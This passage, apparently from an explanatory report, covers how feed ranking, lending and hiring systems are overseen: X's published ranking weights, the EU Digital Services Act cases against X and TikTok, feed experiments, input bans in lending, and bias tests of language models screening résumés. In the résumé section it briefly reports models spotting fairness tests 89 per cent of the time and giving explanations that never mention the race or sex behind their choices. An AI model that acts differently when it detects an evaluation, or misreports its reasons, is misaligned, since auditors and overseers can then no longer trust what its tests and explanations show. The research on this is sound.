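| First example | 1 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Second example | 1 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Facebook, 2018 | 1 | 30 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Twitter, 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.235 | 0.565 |
| X, August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.225 |

Post B ranks higher under all three real sets of weights. X reduced the weight of a reply from 27 likes to 10, but that is still twice what B needs to rank higher.

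Some weights are high partly because people reply to posts far less often than they like them, so a reply needs a large weight to affect the total. The same applies to reports, which carry a weight of −234, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the August 2026 code. If the model estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that this viewer will report post B, B's score falls by 0.234, to below zero. The formula uses the predicted behaviour of one viewer and never counts the likes or reports a post has already received, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

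Weights also show changes in policy. In 2023 the Knight First Amendment Institute said it was good that Twitter did not seem to predict how long a user would pause over a post, because people stare at things they would never choose to share. The 2026 code adds 0.004 for each second of predicted viewing. At that rate, a predicted minute adds 0.24, more than post B's whole score, though the real effect depends on how the model scales its predictions.

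### How much X's learned model replaced

In January 2026 X published a rewritten system. X (2026) states in the code's notes that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A feature here is a fact that engineers chose to calculate and feed to the model, such as an author's reputation score. The new ranking model, adapted from the language model Grok, works from the user's history of likes, replies and shares.

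This claim applies to much less of the system than it suggests. The same notes still describe the weighted sum, a list of filters, a penalty for authors who appear repeatedly and an adjustment for posts from strangers. JOPR counts about 60 predictions in the August code, each with a weight, and five further adjustments after the sum. An author's second post keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third 43.75 per cent. When two people follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. The blogger traced all this with AI's help, so individual details may be wrong, but Li and Gao also report that X kept the additive formula and set the reply weight at 5. People at X still choose what the feed is for, and the model now determines which posts serve that purpose for a given user.

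A disclosure rule reveals much less about the learned part of a ranking system. X sells a blue checkmark to subscribers. The 2023 code multiplied a subscriber's score by 4 for viewers who followed the account and by 2 for those who did not, and anyone could read those numbers and object to them. By September 2025 X had removed or disconnected these boosts and was passing the author's checkmark status to the ranking model as one input among many. Bekavac and Mayer could see that the status was an input, but not whether it raised or lowered a score.

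Bekavac and Mayer found 13 gaps where running code depended on something X had not published. All 30 ranking weights were set to 0.0 in the public version, so running it as published would have given every post a score of zero. Grok labelled posts as "spam", "low quality" or "slop", terms the release did not define. It also labelled posts as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict that, but they could not tell what unpublished services did with the counts.

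The August 2026 release filled the most obvious gap by adding the weights, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X had already published a small trained version of its ranking model in May. Outsiders can use that version to see how the parts fit together, but it is too small to reproduce anyone's real feed. They also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Elon Musk promised in July to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

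*Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that Musk no longer needs programmers to write a political slant into the system, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. The comment offers no test of this. Before the new model, Twitter's own researchers had found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of the seven countries they studied. Nobody would find such a slant by reading a list of weights for likes and replies. Finding it requires testing the whole system, for example by scoring the same post with and without the author's checkmark, which is one of the tests Bekavac and Mayer think researchers should ask for.

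### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act of 2022, the European Union's main law on online platforms, regulates recommendation systems in several ways. Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

- Platforms must set out the main parameters of their recommendation systems in plain language in their terms and conditions (Article 27).
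- Very large platforms must offer at least one version of the feed that does not rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone will like (Article 38).
- They must assess the risks their systems create for elections, fundamental rights, public health and children, among other things, and take reasonable steps to reduce them (Articles 34 and 35).
- They must pay for an independent audit every year (Article 37).
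- They must give approved researchers access to data that is not public, where it is needed to study those risks (Article 40).

The profiling duty is a rule in the strict sense, because an inspector can open the app and look for the option. The duty to take reasonable steps against risks is a standard.

The duty to state the main parameters requires little, although it looks like a rule. A platform could truthfully tell its users that it ranks posts by predicted likes and replies, and that it gives replies more weight because it values conversation. That statement would be accurate whether the reply weight was 2, which puts post A first, or 15, which puts post B first. The Act requires platforms to disclose the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, but not the numerical weights. X published its code voluntarily.

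### Audits and enforcement

The first audit reports suggest that auditors focused more on whether platforms had the required controls than on how their feeds behaved. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined how auditors had tested the duties on recommendation systems. At YouTube, the accounting firm EY changed the user settings, compared the recommendations before and after, and concluded that the settings influenced the main parameters. This test shows that a setting has some effect, but a setting can pass it by changing the feed only slightly. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the two platforms have different users and patterns of use. Early studies by outside researchers were less favourable than the paid audits, finding limited compliance with the user-choice duties and large gaps between the criteria that platforms documented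 and the behaviour researchers could observe, according to a summary in *Agentic AI* (2026).

The European Commission, which supervises the very large platforms, fined X €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches concerning the design of its checkmark, its public archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. None of the breaches concerned ranking, but the fine for obstructing researchers may still matter for it, because regulators need people who can measure what a feed does.

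In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, and named the recommendation system among the things TikTok should change. In July it told Meta to change the design of Facebook and Instagram. On 6 November it preliminarily found that TikTok's For You feed broke the Act through what it called a rabbit hole effect (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The more a user watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. The Commission objected to how TikTok had assessed this risk and to what it had done about it.

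The Commission suggested that TikTok could change its ranking formula by no longer using viewing time as a signal and relying more on what users explicitly ask for, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). The Commission also found that the "not interested" button might not be enough to change what people saw, the same article reports. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". The company can still contest the findings, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

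The case rests on the standard about risk, so perfect disclosure would not have helped TikTok. A company can explain clearly that it recommends more of whatever people watch and still cause the harm that worries the Commission. But such a standard requires evidence of how ranking affects people, which is hard to get.

### What experiments on feeds have found

The largest experiments took place during the 2020 US election, when Meta let outside academics design studies that its staff ran on Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 23,391 consenting Facebook users and 21,373 consenting Instagram users to either the normal feed or one that showed the newest posts first. The study lasted three months.

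People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, and on Facebook the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by roughly two-thirds, while uncivil language became less common. Their political attitudes, their hostility to the other party and their knowledge of politics did not measurably change. In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources and found no change in any of the eight attitudes they measured.

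After the election, while the study was still running, Meta made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues (2024) calculated that the share of misinformation in users' feeds fell by about a quarter in that period. The comparison group therefore saw less misinformation than usual, and readers of the study could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

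Guess and colleagues stood by their findings. They had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Meta was running at the time, and their paper had cautioned that the results might differ in other circumstances. This is a fair defence of the experiment, since random assignment still makes the two groups comparable, but a weaker defence of the way many people used the results. If both sets of figures are right, the emergency measures explain part of the gap in untrustworthy content, but probably not all of it. A feed with 100 untrustworthy posts under the measures would have had about 130 without them, compared with about 167 in the chronological feed. This is a rough check, because the two studies used different data and the measures covered only part of the three months. Only Meta could have settled the question, by running the ordinary algorithm alongside the emergency one.

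Research on Twitter (now X) points to larger effects. Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for 806 users in February 2023 with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of those in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. The study did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

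*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a feed's ranking changes how people feel about the other party. The researchers wrote a browser extension that used a language model to spot posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved those posts up or down the feed. Over ten days of the 2024 campaign, with 1,256 participants, seeing fewer such posts made people's feelings towards the other party about 2 points warmer on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about 2 points colder. The effect is small, but the treatment was short and altered only one kind of post.

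A study published in 2026 may explain why the Meta studies found so little. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on made some political opinions more conservative, including views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and on the war in Ukraine. Switching it off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

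The Meta experiment switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it for years, so its null result doesn't rule out that the algorithm had shaped their views earlier. This is a problem for the duty to offer a feed without profiling, which platforms can meet with a chronological feed. A user who switches to that feed still has the list of accounts that the old one helped to build.

### Why there is no agreed wrong decision

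People disagree about what a feed should achieve, so they have no agreed test of whether it ranks posts well. They do have one for a refused loan, which was a mistake if the applicant would have repaid, even though the lender never finds out. A change to a feed can improve it by one measure and make it worse by another. The chronological feed in the Meta study showed more civil but less reliable content. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but users might have seen less from people who disagreed with them.

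Even the meaning of a reply is disputed. Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, since writing one takes effort. In their data, replies made up 33 per cent of the reactions to posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46 per cent for high-credibility ones. In a simulation of X's system, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. Holding back posts that were unlikely to attract replies or quotes worked better. But people also reply because they are furious. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study of 715 X users, which found that the algorithm favoured posts that clashed with users' stated values, because users engage more with content they disagree with. A law that rewarded replies as a mark of quality could therefore promote the posts lawmakers wanted to suppress.

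The harm is also hard to trace to a single decision. One video about loneliness may comfort the person who watches it, but the Commission's complaint about TikTok concerns the effect of watching many of them. A refused borrower can ask for the reasons and contest them, but a TikTok user has no single recommendation to appeal. People usually don't know when their posts rank low, and moving one person's post up would push someone else's down.

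Lawmakers therefore cannot limit the rate of wrong decisions, which would be the most direct kind of oversight rule. They can require procedures, such as disclosure and a second feed, but platforms can follow these without changing the main feed. They can set a standard, as the Act does for risk, but a platform may not learn what the standard requires until the regulator accuses it of a breach. Or they can ban the use of a particular input to the ranking, as the Commission suggests for viewing time. Anyone with access to the live system could check compliance with that ban, but a model can often predict from likes and past choices what a person will keep watching, so the feed might change less than the regulator hopes. Piccardi and colleagues showed that outsiders can test such a change in a web browser without the platform's permission, but their method does not work in phone apps, where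 most people see their feeds.

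## Bans on using certain data, and the proxies that remain

An input rule is an oversight rule that forbids a system to use certain data. A ban on using viewing time in a feed would be one example. In lending and hiring, input rules usually cover protected characteristics, the traits such as race, sex or age on which the law forbids discrimination, and often obvious stand-ins for them. US law, for instance, bans asking most loan applicants about race. Amsterdam left nationality out of Smart Check, but the first version was still biased against applicants without Dutch nationality.

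### Three ways to use data linked to race

A lender commits disparate treatment when it decides differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. It can do this directly, for example by adding points for white applicants, or through a proxy, a permitted piece of data that carries information about race. A lender that wants to avoid Black borrowers but can't ask about race might refuse applicants from certain postcodes. A lender can also use data that predict repayment and happen to differ between groups, such as income or past late payments. This is lawful unless it causes a disparate impact, a gap between groups without sufficient justification.

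The lender uses the postcode and the late payments for different purposes, but a learned model has no purpose to examine. Suppose a lender has records of 2,000 borrowers, half from group A and half from B. Five per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B default, regardless of where they live.

| District | Group A | Group B | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 200 | 800 | 90 | 9% |
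| West | 800 | 200 | 60 | 6% |

Suppose a borrower's district adds nothing to a prediction of default once the borrower's group is known. A model trained without group data will still give weight to the district, because borrowers in the east default more often. The district improves the model's predictions only by serving as a proxy for the group, even though nobody chose it for that purpose.

With the break-even risk of 7.7 per cent from the earlier loan example, the lender would approve everyone in the west and refuse everyone in the east, which includes 80 per cent of group B and 20 per cent of group A. A model that used group membership would have refused all of group B and nobody in group A. Because of the input rule, the 200 members of group B who live in the west get loans, while the 200 members of group A who live in the east are refused them.

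Most real data are partly predictors of the outcome and partly proxies for group membership. Income, for example, predicts repayment within each group but is also correlated with which group a person belongs to. An analyst can separate the two by checking how well income predicts repayment among people of the same group, but that requires data on group membership, which the American rule stops most lenders from collecting.

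### "If the model never sees race, it cannot discriminate by race"

This is the usual argument for input rules, and it has four steps.

1. The model's data contain no field for race.
2. Without that field, the model has no information about race.
3. A model with no information about race cannot treat people differently because of it.
4. Treating people differently because of race is the only kind of racial discrimination.

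An inspector can confirm that a field is missing, but a model may still be able to infer the information from other data. In the example above, anyone who knows that a borrower lives in the east can guess group B and be right 80 per cent of the time. Whether discrimination consists only of different treatment is also disputed, and American lending law covers disparate impact as well.

However, the failure of this argument does not prove that models without a race field discriminate, because a model may be able to infer someone's race and still make the same decision.

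In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the law professor Talia Gillis argues that regulators cannot control a model's outputs just by restricting its inputs. Some inputs reflect existing inequality. If employers underpay women, deleting the field for sex still leaves women's lower incomes in the data. Other inputs are poor measurements, such as credit reports that contain mistakes. A machine-learning model with many such inputs can reproduce the differences between groups that the ban was meant to prevent.

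A regulator could respond by banning more inputs or by allowing only a short approved list. Gillis argues that this could make matters worse, because people poorly served by traditional credit data may need newer kinds of data to show that they are safe borrowers. She proposes that regulators test the results of lending models instead. Her example is a hypothetical lender built from real mortgage applications in Boston. She had to simulate the defaults, so the example is better evidence that these problems can happen than of how large they are.

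Input rules still have the advantage of being clear in advance, like other fixed rules. An inspector can check compliance by reading the list of variables, without data on anyone's race or repayment. The rules also protect people from being judged by their group. Nine in ten members of group B would repay, so a lender that refused them all would be punishing most of them for what others did.

This last argument supports banning the trait more than it supports relying on the data that remain, since members of group A in the east also lose their loans because of other people's defaults. The ban does rule out the harshest policy, refusing all of group B, but a lender can comply and still turn most of that group away.

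### Measuring discrimination by profit

*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) shows how a rule about which data lenders may use can affect loan prices. It examines 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 on a large American online lending platform. Software made all the approval and pricing decisions, without using race or sex.

Their method assumes that a lender that prices risk accurately should earn about the same return from every group. A lower return from one group suggests that its members paid too little for their risk, and a higher return suggests that they paid too much. The researchers measured profit by the internal rate of return, the yearly rate at which the repayments are worth what the lender paid out. A lender that pays out 100 and gets back 110 a year later has a rate of 10 per cent.

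The simpler test of comparing default rates between groups can mislead. Even if a lender applies the same cut-off to everyone, approving all applicants whose risk of default is below 10 per cent, one group's borrowers may default more often because more of them are just below the cut-off.

The platform had no data on race or sex, so the researchers estimated them from surnames, addresses and first names. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1 per cent and loans to men 8.3 per cent, a difference of about 80 dollars a year for every 10,000 dollars outstanding.

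Two explanations other than mispriced risk do not seem to account for these gaps. The platform deliberately sought higher returns on riskier loans, but Black and male borrowers were among the riskier groups, so this policy should have made their loans more profitable. The gaps also did not seem to come from some groups shopping around for better offers, because they remained when the researchers estimated returns as if every approved applicant had taken the first offer.

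The most likely cause was poor calibration, meaning that predicted and actual default rates did not match. The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same variables, again without race or sex. Their model clearly underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. The platform's own pricing was consistent with this, since among people charged the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

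In the two districts, for example, the model rates group B's risk at 8.4 per cent on average, although 10 per cent default, and group A's at 6.6 per cent, although 5 per cent default. A model without data on group membership underestimates the risk of the higher-risk group and overestimates that of the lower-risk group, unless its other data account for the whole difference between them.

When the researchers added their estimates of race and sex to the model, its predictions matched actual defaults for every group. Using data on about 125,000 later applications, including refused ones, they calculated that this model would lower the approval rate for Black applicants by about 3 percentage points and raise it for women by about 1.5 points. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men.

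A lender cannot legally make this correction, because using race or sex to set the terms of a loan is disparate treatment. But leaving the model unchanged could also be unlawful. Coots and colleagues argue that creditworthiness is the only business reason American courts have accepted for unequal loan terms, and these gaps were not due to creditworthiness. The ban on considering sex was partly meant to protect women, but on this platform it seems to have made their loans more expensive.

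The study covers one platform, and its profit comparison includes only people who got loans. A lender that refused Black applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly would pass the test. The method also takes default rates as given. If one group defaults more often because employers discriminate against its members, the most accurate pricing will charge them more.

### Earnest and the college default rate

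In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced that the lender Earnest would pay $2.5 million and change how it assesses applicants (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). One allegation concerned its practice of scoring applicants for student loan refinancing partly on their college's Cohort Default Rate, a federal measure of how often loans connected with a particular college end in default.

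The press release presents the case as one about artificial intelligence. The settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes the refinancing model of that time as a scorecard for which people chose the variables and weights they thought would predict default. Earnest used the college rate until 13 September 2017. The Attorney General alleged that it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to lose points, affecting both approvals and loan terms. Earnest denied breaking the law, and neither document gives the size of the gap.

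The college rate is hard to classify. There is no sign in the documents that Earnest chose it to reveal race, and it could plausibly help predict repayment, since colleges differ in what their graduates earn. But an applicant with a good salary and no missed payments could still lose points because of other former students' repayment records. Testing whether the rate was useful would mean checking whether it still predicted default among applicants of the same race with similar incomes and credit records. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest had no firm procedure for deciding whether its variables predicted default, and had never tested its models for disparate impact.

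The settlement bars Earnest from using the college default rate or a school's rank as an input to any current or future model. It does not mention degree type, another educational variable in Earnest's models. A model could also infer part of a college's default rate from other data, such as the size of a graduate's debt. The settlement partly addresses this risk by requiring Earnest to test its lending models every year for compliance with anti-discrimination law.

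The settlement bans Earnest from using the college default rate as an input, but it goes further on immigration status. Until June 2023 Earnest automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor holders of a green card, the permit for permanent residents. The settlement ends this practice and also forbids Earnest to use or design any model that replicates it. The ban on replication matters because a model trained on past decisions can learn a rule that its developers have deleted. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest had designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions.

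### Language models that read résumés

Input rules are harder to apply to résumés than to scorecards, because a résumé is mostly free text. To study bias in language models, researchers often send the models identical applications under different names, a method economists first used on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on applications for about 6,000 real American job advertisements, asking whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview.

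The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose candidates with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. A large field experiment with human employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. An employer that replaced its 2023 model with a newer one could therefore have reversed the direction of its bias without changing the inputs.

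*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that the wording around a résumé can also affect bias. The models showed almost no bias when short prompts told them not to discriminate. The researchers then kept that instruction but added details such as the company's name, location and culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. With these changes, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 per cent. When asked to explain their decisions, the models never mentioned race or sex.

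A later study, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found no clear bias when it varied only the names on applications for jobs, loans and emergency care and sent them to five recent models. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a difference after correction for the number of comparisons. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any difference linked to race, or larger. In the most obvious tests, the models were shown identical applications side by side under different names. When later asked what the request was for, they identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time.

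These results conflict less than they seem to, because Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models and used minimal prompts, the setting in which Karvonen and Marks had also found little bias. But an employer would learn little from a minimal-prompt test about a system whose real prompt includes two pages on company culture. The preference for women is also not universal. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites one study that found it in nearly all of 22 models, and another in which ChatGPT's assessments followed the gendered wording of the job advertisements.

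### Résumés without names

Résumés without names can still contain clues to a candidate's ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) turned 100 résumés written for jobs in Singapore into 4,000 variants without names. The variants differed only in languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies, such as helping at a mosque or building computers. The 18 models tested could identify the intended ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. They tended to favour the variants associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, and to rank those associated with Malay and Indian candidates lowest. The average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups was 6 to 7 percentage points.

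Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, found that clues to a person's background can remain in a résumé without affecting the decision. They wrote 620 résumés for Australian jobs, all listing English as the only language, and varied the text about community work and interests. Nine models identified the intended background about 76 per cent of the time. But when the models scored the candidates from 0 to 100, the scores of minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points on average.

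The form of the question also affected the result. When Chen and Xiao made the models choose between two résumés, one comparison gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold that American agencies use as a rule of thumb. The apparent bias disappeared when the models could declare a tie. Forced choice cannot explain the Singapore result, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties and also scored candidates one at a time.

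The languages may explain part of the disagreement. They were by far the strongest clue to ethnicity in the Singapore study, but Chen and Xiao kept them the same for everyone. The studies also measured different things. Tan and colleagues counted how often each group got the top score for a job, so a difference of one point could decide the outcome, as it can when a recruiter opens only the first 60 files.

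It is less clear why minority candidates did worse in Singapore when many of the American tests favoured them. Developers may have trained their models to pass the familiar test with names but not to ignore hobbies. But Karvonen and Marks also removed names, used membership of a college alumni network instead, and found that models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges. The direction of bias may depend on the country and the clues used. If so, a test in one labour market is weak evidence of how models behave in another.

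### Why a list of banned variables fails on free text

A list of banned variables works when data come in labelled fields, because an inspector can check whether a scorecard includes the college default rate. A résumé has no field for most of what it reveals, and several weak clues can together indicate a person's gender. Suppose a hobby is twice as common among women as among men. In a pool with equal numbers of each, the odds that someone who lists it is a woman are 2 to 1. Five such clues, if independent, raise the odds to 32 to 1, a probability of about 97 per cent. In one test by Tan and colleagues, a model's accuracy score for predicting gender rose from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

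Words that few people would think to ban can still reveal an applicant's sex. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from 30 real applicant profiles, pairing each profile with 40 different names. They then removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. Using only which words appeared, a simple program could still identify whether the original name was male or female, with 83 per cent accuracy for ChatGPT's résumés and 88 per cent for Gemini's. One of the best clues was *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a skilled worker, which the models used more often for women. These clues came from the models, so an applicant who used one to write her résumé could reveal her sex through words she had not chosen. The program could barely distinguish German names from Turkish ones, and the study did not test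 whether the gender clues affected hiring.

An employer could delete whole sections of a CV, such as hobbies and volunteering, but some of that material is relevant to the job. Membership of a robotics club may suggest both that an applicant is male and that he can build a robot. Deleting these sections also penalises people whose best evidence of ability comes from unpaid work.

Karvonen and Marks tried applying the ban inside the model. They compared the numbers a language model computes while reading examples associated with different races and sexes, found the pattern that separated the groups, and set it to a neutral midpoint whenever the model read a résumé. This reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 per cent, even when the only clue to race was a college. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The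 change requires access to the model's internal workings, which an employer that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. The researchers had to check that it worked by comparing how often the model chose candidates from each group, and an inspector couldn't confirm this from a list of inputs.

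## Tests of unequal outcomes

An outcome test can catch a résumé screener that infers an applicant's sex from hobbies or word choice, because an inspector needs to know only who applied and who succeeded. But American law doesn't forbid every gap between groups. Under disparate impact, its main outcome test, a firm may justify the gap, and the people it turned down may then propose a better method.

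### The three steps

The Supreme Court introduced the test in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for some jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was closely related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it read the law as covering the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

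Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, has set out three steps since Congress amended it in 1991.

1. The person who sues must show that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that meets its needs with a smaller disparity.

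The lender described earlier approved everyone in the west and refused everyone in the east, so it approved 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. An applicant from group B would say that the use of districts caused the gap. The lender would reply that 9 per cent of eastern borrowers default, compared with 6 per cent of western borrowers. The applicant could then show that a model using each borrower's payment history instead of their district predicts default equally well and approves more of group B.

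The first step requires more than a comparison of totals. In *Wards Cove* (1989), most of the cannery workers at an Alaskan salmon company were not white, while most workers in its other jobs were. The Supreme Court held that the workers had to identify the specific practice responsible for the difference. This is hard when a hiring process uses four or five tools, although the 1991 amendment lets people challenge the whole process if they can show that its parts can't be separated. The amendment also reversed the part of *Wards Cove* that required workers to disprove the employer's justification.

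How strong the justification must be is now in dispute. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, an employer whose test has a disparate impact normally needs a validation study showing that the test predicts or reflects job performance. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, rejects this requirement and counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for one kind of study alone. It argues that an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Almost any model that predicts its target would meet that standard. The opinion also treats aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores as presumptively job-related.

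The advisers' main objection is constitutional. They argue that an employer who fears liability for a gap will make decisions by race to close it, and that the government may not encourage this. Their example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself unlawful discrimination. The risk is real, since hiring by group is the easiest way to satisfy a numerical test. But the advisers would treat disparate impact only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination, which is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the courts had found no such intention. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination in that case, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced a new written test on the day Title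 VII took effect.

The opinion doesn't bind the courts, and private individuals can still sue. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had already told its staff to close most complaints that rest on disparate impact alone, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*.

### The four-fifths rule of thumb

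Analysts measure a disparity with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The four-fifths rule sets a threshold of 0.8 for this ratio.

The figure of 0.8 was a compromise, not a number derived from evidence about how large a gap does harm. In 1971 California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled a panel of 32 specialists to write guidelines on job tests. Some wanted a threshold of 70 per cent and others 90, according to Dan Biddle's *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2005). Panel members also wanted a statistical test, but they thought the commission's field staff could not be expected to carry one out. California published the 80 per cent rule in 1972, and the federal agencies adopted it in the 1978 guidelines.

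A test of statistical significance instead estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if both groups had the same prospects. Courts often look for a gap of about two standard deviations, and chance would produce one at least that large roughly one time in 20. Either of the two tests can flag a gap that the other does not.

| Employer | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | Probability of such a gap by chance |
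|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.75 | More than 50% |
| Large | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | About 0.5% |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but hiring one more person from group B would bring its ratio to 1. The large employer passes easily, although its gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The ratio measures the size of a gap, and the significance test measures how sure one can be that chance doesn't explain it. The 1978 guidelines take both into account. A gap small enough to pass the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small.

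The ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. A lender that approves 98 per cent of group A and 96 per cent of group B has an impact ratio of 0.98, but it refuses members of group B twice as often. When a lender approves almost everyone, the four-fifths rule detects only very large differences in refusal rates. A lender that approves 98 per cent of one group fails the test only if it approves less than 78.4 per cent of the other.

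The EEOC may soon withdraw the guidelines containing the rule. On 16 October 2026 it sent the White House's regulatory reviewers a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its version, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The agency planned for the change to take effect in January 2027. The three steps are in the statute and would remain, so employers would still have to justify a test, but without the guidelines' instructions for doing so. A separate proposal, at an earlier stage, would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. That change may matter more than the loss of the threshold, because no one can calculate an impact ratio without such records.

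### How the ratio depends on who applies

Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of the 1,000 applicants from group B. The impact ratio is 50/60, or 0.83, and the lender passes. It then advertises in places it had neglected, and 500 more people from group B apply. They have weaker credit records on average, and 30 per cent of them pass. The approval rate for group B becomes

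(500 + 150) ÷ 1,500 = 43.3 per cent

and the ratio falls to 43.3/60, or 0.72. The lender now fails, although it uses the same model and cut-off, and every earlier applicant would get the same answer. It has also lent to 150 more people from group B.

The opposite change makes a lender look better. Suppose the lender closes a branch, and as a result 300 of the original 1,000 applicants from group B do not apply, only 60 of whom would have been approved. The lender then approves 440 of the remaining 700, or 62.9 per cent, which is higher than group A's rate. The approval rates show no disparity against group B, even though it receives 60 fewer loans.

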